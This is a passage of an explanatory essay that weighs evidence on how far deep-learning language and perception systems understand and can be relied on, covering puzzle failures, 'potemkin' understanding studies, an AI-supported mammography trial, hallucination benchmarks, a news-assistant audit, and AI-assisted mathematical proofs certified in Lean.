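The Apple researchers replied that the models had already failed on smaller versions of River Crossing. They also reported that giving a model the exact procedure for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping puzzles did not help. Not knowing the method therefore could not explain its failures on them.

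The failures on Tower of Hanoi could still come from occasional slips. A model that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time would complete the five-disk puzzle 97% of the time, the ten-disk puzzle 36% of the time and the twelve-disk puzzle 2% of the time. On a graph this looks like a sudden collapse, although the model is equally good at every move. The failures on River Crossing are better evidence of a weakness in planning, because its solutions are short but each move offers several choices. Neither puzzle tests reading much. The rules take a few sentences, and a person who understood them perfectly would probably also make a mistake in a thousand moves.

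### Defining a concept and using it

GPT-4o correctly explained that an ABAB rhyme scheme rhymes alternate lines. When asked to fill in a line of such a poem, it chose a word that did not rhyme, and when asked about the result, it acknowledged the failure. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, call this mismatch between explaining a concept and applying it a potemkin, after the fake villages that Potemkin is said to have built to impress visitors.

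"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The table shows how often, in per cent, they then made mistakes in using a concept they had defined correctly.

| | Judging examples | Writing examples | Editing examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5 | 23 | 29 |
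| GPT-4o | 26.5 | 38 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5 | 39 | 52 |
| Qwen2-VL | 33 | 62 | 52 |
| All seven models | 27.5 | 40 | 40 |

Mancoridis and colleagues doubled their figures so that 100% would mean guessing, and the first column shows half of each published figure. Their overall rate of 55% therefore means that models misjudged about 28% of the examples.

They did not give the same tasks to people. They argue that anyone who can define a concept clearly can also use it, and they show examples of mistakes that no such person would make. That seems right for rhyme but is less convincing for game theory, where plenty of students can recite a definition and still get the exercises wrong.

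A second experiment does not depend on this assumption. Models produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later judged their own work. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 31%, but the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did so about 2% of the time. Reasoning apparently made the models more consistent but not always better at using a concept, since DeepSeek-R1 made more editing mistakes than most of the others.

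These models are now old, but newer studies have found a similar gap. A model might be told that a shopper picks up a sealed carton of sour milk, then asked whether the shopper knows it is sour (no) and whether the shopper will pay for it (probably yes). *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares these two kinds of question on a test called SimpleToM. A Llama model recognised what a person knew 99.4% of the time, but correctly predicted or judged the person's behaviour only 27.5% of the time. Other models had gaps as small as 21 percentage points.

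However, the gap depends on the test. On another set of stories it was at most 8.5 points, and on a third a Qwen model did better on the applied questions. The researchers also recovered part of the loss by changing how they used the models, so the models already had some of the ability, but the original method did not elicit it.

*Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026) reports a related difficulty in stronger models on harder tasks. In the video game Minecraft, models had to discover how something works and then use what they had found. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 21% to 26% of the time on their own, and 59% to 64% of the time with hints about what to investigate and help with the discovery. The study attributes the remaining failures to applying the knowledge, but only by subtracting the other causes, so they could reflect any other difficulty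 with the game. The models also worked through a system that can write and run code, so the test does not measure deep learning alone, or reading in particular.

### What a test of behaviour can establish

Most of the older failures had known fixes. Better training examples reduced the errors on HANS and solved the "jump" problem in SCAN. Larger language models, tuned on similar sentences, solved the Winograd schemas. Putting the fact in the prompt removes the reversal curse. In each case a deep network succeeded where an earlier one had failed, which counts against the view that no deep network could.

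The failures that studies still reported in 2026 are instead failures of reliability, the part of Marcus's claim that has held up best. A model can have all the information it needs to solve a word problem and still use a number it should ignore. It can state what the shopper knows and then ignore this when predicting the shopper's behaviour. More knowledge would not obviously help with either. However, some of the evidence comes from open models such as Llama and Qwen, and the strongest commercial models may do better.

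Exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that the second line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and a few questions will expose the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues put this formally. Let $f(x)$ be a test-taker's verdict on whether $x$ is a valid example of a concept, and $f^*(x)$ the correct verdict. A set of questions $S$ is a good exam for people if, for every $f$ that a person might hold,

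$$f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{for all } x\in S\quad\Rightarrow\quad f=f^*$$

A language model might use some other $f$ that no person would, answer every question in $S$ correctly and still be wrong elsewhere. So a high score on a human exam is weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a person. A low score is also weaker evidence that a model lacks understanding, because it may fail an easy puzzle by running out of space, whereas a child who fails the same puzzle has probably not understood it.

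In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell regards AI as a kind of "alien intelligence" and recommends studying it with the methods psychologists use with babies and animals, who cannot explain their answers either. A cautionary example is a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. It tapped out the right answers with a hoof, but it was responding to small, unintended movements by its questioners. Researchers discovered this by using questioners who did not know the answers.

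The best language experiments have controls of this sort. Hiding the premise shows how much a classifier can do without it, a rule that ignores the changed word can't get both of the paired Winograd sentences right, and adding harmless filler separates the effect of length from that of a misleading number. Each control rules out one shortcut, but no set of controls can rule out every shortcut a network might have found. For someone who only needs the right answers, this matters less if the test questions resemble the ones the model will face. A model that correctly answers 95% of a random sample of exam questions should do about as well on similar questions, whatever method it uses, but few people use language models mainly to answer exam questions.

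## How far perception and language systems can be relied on in use

People who rely on an AI system need to know how often it will be wrong on their own work, with the staff and equipment they have. Researchers can measure this unusually well in breast screening, because most of the cancers that a screening misses are diagnosed within a few years. Records for language systems are less complete, and their most impressive successes, in mathematics, involved people or proof checkers as well as a network.

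### A convolutional network in breast screening

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a Swedish trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or AI-supported screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The software sorted examinations by risk, so that one radiologist read the low-risk ones and two read the high-risk ones. It also marked suspicious areas in the images.

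The trial used Transpara version 1.7.0, according to Hall (2026) in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*. Another screening study, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, describes Transpara as based on a convolutional neural network, the kind of network that gave deep learning its reputation in vision.

In the table below, interval cancers are cancers that doctors diagnosed after a clear screening, either before the next one or within two years. The counts come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

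| | With AI support | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The rate of interval cancers per woman was 12% lower with AI support. This difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.65 to 1.18, but news reports presented it as a reduction. The trial's main aim was to rule out a rise of more than 20%, and it did.

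The difference in the share of cancers found at screening is statistically significant, but it needs some care too. That share is

$$\frac{\text{found at screening}}{\text{found at screening}+\text{interval cancers}}$$

so it rises whenever screening finds more cancers, even if no interval cancer is prevented. With 338 cancers found at screening and the control group's 93 interval cancers, it would already be 78.4%, which is about two-thirds of the way from 73.8% to 80.5%. Random assignment should have put about the same number of cancers in each group, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more in the AI group. Some of these were probably cancers that would have surfaced after the two years, and others may never have caused harm. Later screening rounds should help to show how many were worth finding early.

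At least one radiologist read every examination, so the trial did not test a network working alone. Gommers told ecancer that the study doesn't support replacing radiologists. The main gain was in radiologists' time, with interim results showing a 44% cut in readings. If every examination had either one or two readings, about 88% had only one. The trial covered a single country, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists.

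Results for software reading alone are less clear-cut. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, an AI system read mammograms from 115,973 cases at five screening services. It detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, against 7.54 for the first human reader, but it would have recalled 65 women per 1,000 for further tests instead of 55. Whether the extra detections justify the extra recalls depends on what happens after the recall, which is why screening programmes have a second reader or a panel.

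Even with AI support, screening missed about one cancer in five. Doctors can still rely on it because they know the miss rate and know that it compares well with the alternative. They can measure this because the question is narrow and the answer eventually becomes clear. A review of AI in medicine, *Augmentation or erosion?*, separates perceptual tasks like this one from open-ended reasoning, where a doctor must turn unstructured information into a list of possible diagnoses and a plan. Most uses of language models are closer to open-ended reasoning.

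### Guessing when the answer is unknown

A language model that can't answer a question may still produce an answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often this happens with AA-Omniscience, a set of about 6,000 factual questions on subjects such as law, medicine and software. Models answer from memory, without searching the web, so the test comes close to measuring deep learning alone. The firm's "hallucination rate" is

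$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{questions not answered correctly}}$$

The name is a little misleading, because the rate measures how a model behaves once it has reached the limit of its knowledge, not the share of all its answers that are wrong. Suppose one model gets 80 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 10, while another gets 40 right, gets 15 wrong and declines 45. The first has a rate of 50% and the second a rate of 25%, although the first makes fewer mistakes and a larger share of its answers are right (89% against 73%). A model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%.

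Leading models differ widely there. In November 2026 the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In late October it was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. All four are deep networks, so deep networks don't inevitably have a high rate. The range within Google's models is even wider, since Artificial Analysis measured 88% for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. These differences are also consistent with the theorem by Kalai and colleagues, which allows for models trained to abstain.

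The low rates may not fully carry over to other uses. A cautious model may decline questions it would have answered correctly, and the models ran at different effort settings. Each question also covers only a single fact. In a long answer, a model would have to pick out the one uncertain sentence among thirty, which a test of short questions doesn't measure.

### An audit of news assistants

*News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC in October 2025, reports a test closer to ordinary use. In mid-2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put questions about the news to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and their journalists graded about 3,000 answers in 14 languages.

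They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sources were missing, misleading or wrong in 31%, and 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information. For example, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope after his death. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing. The assistants declined to answer only about one question in 200.

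The 45% includes answers with correct facts but a bad citation, so it is not an error rate in the usual sense. The journalists had also asked the assistants to use their own broadcasters' reports where possible, which made citations matter more. News organisations compete with assistants for readers, and nobody graded human-written answers to the same standard. The 20% for accuracy is the better guide to whether a reader would have been misinformed, and it is still far too high for anyone who doesn't plan to check the answers.

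These assistants searched the web, so the audit doesn't isolate what their networks had learned, but it does show that access to the right documents was not enough to make their answers reliable. The models behind the assistants have since been replaced, with the biggest change at Google, whose later models scored well on AA-Omniscience. But that test is not about news, so a good score on it is no substitute for repeating the audit.

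### Claude Code and the meaning of "alone"

Many current products give a language model tools besides a search engine. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, lets the model write programs, run them and correct them when they fail. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus calls Claude Code neurosymbolic and its success a "massive vindication" of his position. At the centre of its leaked source code, he found 3,167 lines of conventional code with 486 branch points, consisting largely of if-then rules. He argues that Anthropic wrote this code because a neural network alone was too erratic.

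He is right about the category, because the model passes work to an interpreter, a program that runs code exactly as written. He took the same position in his 2018 paper.

The if-then rules are weaker evidence than he suggests, because almost any large program is full of them. To find out what makes Claude Code good, someone would have to swap the model or remove the rules, leaving the other unchanged. The BabyVision picture puzzles allow a rough version of this comparison. Running code raised Qwen3.8-27B's score by about 20 points, while Qwen3.8-27B without code scored about 37 points higher than its predecessor. Even if training on similar puzzles inflated the second figure, it would be hard to argue that better networks no longer matter.

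Critics of Marcus also object that he has changed what he is defending. In *The Algebraic Mind* he argued that a mind needs variables, and operations on variables, as part of how it represents the world. In Claude Code, the network works out what the user wants and writes the program, and the interpreter runs it without any representation of what it is for. The interpreter makes execution exact, which networks are bad at, but it contributes nothing to understanding the request. If a user asks for the old log files to be deleted and the model writes a command that deletes the new ones, the interpreter will delete the new ones.

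The objection seems largely correct for language. Marcus partly allows for it, since he calls neurosymbolic AI a starting point and still wants systems with explicit knowledge and models of the world. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, by Belle and Marcus, describes the field as a "broad church". But if any network with an interpreter attached counts as neurosymbolic, then "deep learning alone is not enough" is true of most products and tells us little about whether networks understand language. It tells us more about reliability, because developers add interpreters to avoid mistakes that networks make in exact work and ordinary programs don't.

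### Finding a proof

The symbolic part's contribution is easy to see in mathematics, because finding a proof is separate from checking it. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Marcus rightly counts AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry as neurosymbolic. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days.

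A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems with language models that read them and wrote proofs in English, within the contest's time limit of four and a half hours. OpenAI said that its model had no tools or internet access. The networks no longer needed a symbolic system to solve these problems, but people still had to check the proofs. Former medallists graded OpenAI's, and the Olympiad's coordinators graded Google's.

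In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, calls it the first somewhat famous problem that a language model had resolved. Nine outside mathematicians checked the proof and confirmed the result, but their check does not show whether the model ran code while looking for it. The Olympiad is therefore better evidence about deep learning alone.

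Certifying can also be very quick. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is that a certain kind of polynomial map can always be undone by another polynomial map. A counterexample is a short list of polynomials. To check it, one calculates a determinant, confirms that it is a nonzero constant, and finds two inputs with the same output. On a Sunday in July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample found with Claude. Others had verified it by the next morning in London, according to *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026).

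The Riemann hypothesis was far harder on both counts. It dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value. Alpöge released a proof on 20 November 2026 after months of work with Claude. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a statement in which Alpöge says he set out to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and guided the work to the right analogous case. He writes that Claude then "far outpaced me" and supplied dozens of striking steps.

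*Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but stresses that it needed a gifted mathematician, Lean, and Mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that people built over years. All of that is true, but it is less clear how much Lean helped with the discovery. Alpöge says that he and Claude "also formalized the arguments", which suggests that the ideas came first. Still, with a proof this long, errors that Lean caught along the way may well have steered the work.

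### Certifying it

The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. *AI is turning math into a science* (Cutts, 2026) estimates that reading them would take more than 13 years of full-time work. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the ordinary-language version at 60,000 pages. Alpöge's original figure of 250,000 was a joke. Nobody could have certified the result the way the Olympiad's graders certified theirs.

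*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how mathematicians certified the proof in Alpöge's code in about a day by checking four things. First, the formal statement had to mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, and experts had already vetted the version in Mathlib. Second, the code had to compile, and dozens of people confirmed that it did. Third, the code had to prove that exact statement, so volunteers put the statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to compare it with the theorem in the code. Fourth, every step had to be valid. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each inference, accepted the proof, as did several checkers written by other people.

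Andrew Sutherland of MIT logged many of these checks. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. The axioms matter because a Lean file can declare new ones, so a dishonest proof could assume its conclusion. One independent checker took less than half an hour to check the whole proof.

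Proof checkers are programs too, and AI models found a number of bugs in them during 2026. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes the remedy, a checker with its own formal proof of correctness. Two such checkers accepted the Riemann proof.

A checker does more than catch mistakes at the end. Suppose that a model finds a valid proof in only 1% of its attempts, independently each time. With a perfect checker to throw out the failures, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

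$$1-(1-0.01)^n$$

which is 99.3% for 500 attempts. The model is still wrong 99% of the time, but the system around it almost never gives a wrong answer. Triumphs in mathematics therefore show what networks can find, and reveal very little about how far to trust a single unchecked answer.

Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had turned out to be wrong. He gives no totals, and people may choose to formalise the results they already trust, but the difference is what one would expect if networks can find correct arguments without reliably recognising incorrect ones.

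The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that a proof should give people insight, which this one so far does not. That is a fair complaint about the proof's value to mathematics, but it doesn't affect whether the theorem is true. For trust, it is rather encouraging that people can rely on a result without understanding how a network reached it.

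### Why ordinary language is harder to certify

A computer can't settle the first of the four checks on the Riemann proof, which is whether the formal statement says what people mean. That is a question about language, and experts had to answer it. Lean can certify a formal argument that differs from the written one. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen as showing that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations does not correspond to the written proof. Lean's certification of the formal argument was therefore no evidence that the written one was correct.

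Experts can check the formal statement of one famous theorem very carefully. But somebody who asks an assistant whether a lease allows subletting would need formal versions of the lease, the relevant law and the question, and producing these is most of the work. Many questions also depend on facts that no derivation can supply. For example, the right answer to "Who is pope?" changes over time, and a proof checker cannot derive the fact that Francis has died.

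Without a checker, making many attempts helps much less. A second model can pick the most convincing of 500 answers about the lease, but that answer may still be wrong, particularly if both models learned the same mistake. Software can be partly checked, since failing a test proves a program is faulty, but a program that passes may still fail on an untested case. Citations can also be partly checked. A computer can confirm that a link works, but deciding whether the page supports the claim requires reading it.

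People can do the checking instead, as radiologists did in Sweden. Reading each mammogram once instead of twice saves time, but checking an assistant's news summary means reading the articles, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. Marcus argues for this reason that progress in mathematics will not carry over easily to medicine or business. The evidence so far supports him, although it is more about checking than understanding.

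These records don't compare perception and language on equal terms. The Swedish software was used for one question about one kind of image, with a radiologist always present, while the news assistants were asked whatever journalists chose. A language study closer to the Swedish trial would randomly assign half the lawyers in a large firm to review contracts with an assistant and half without one, then record for several years which clauses they had missed.
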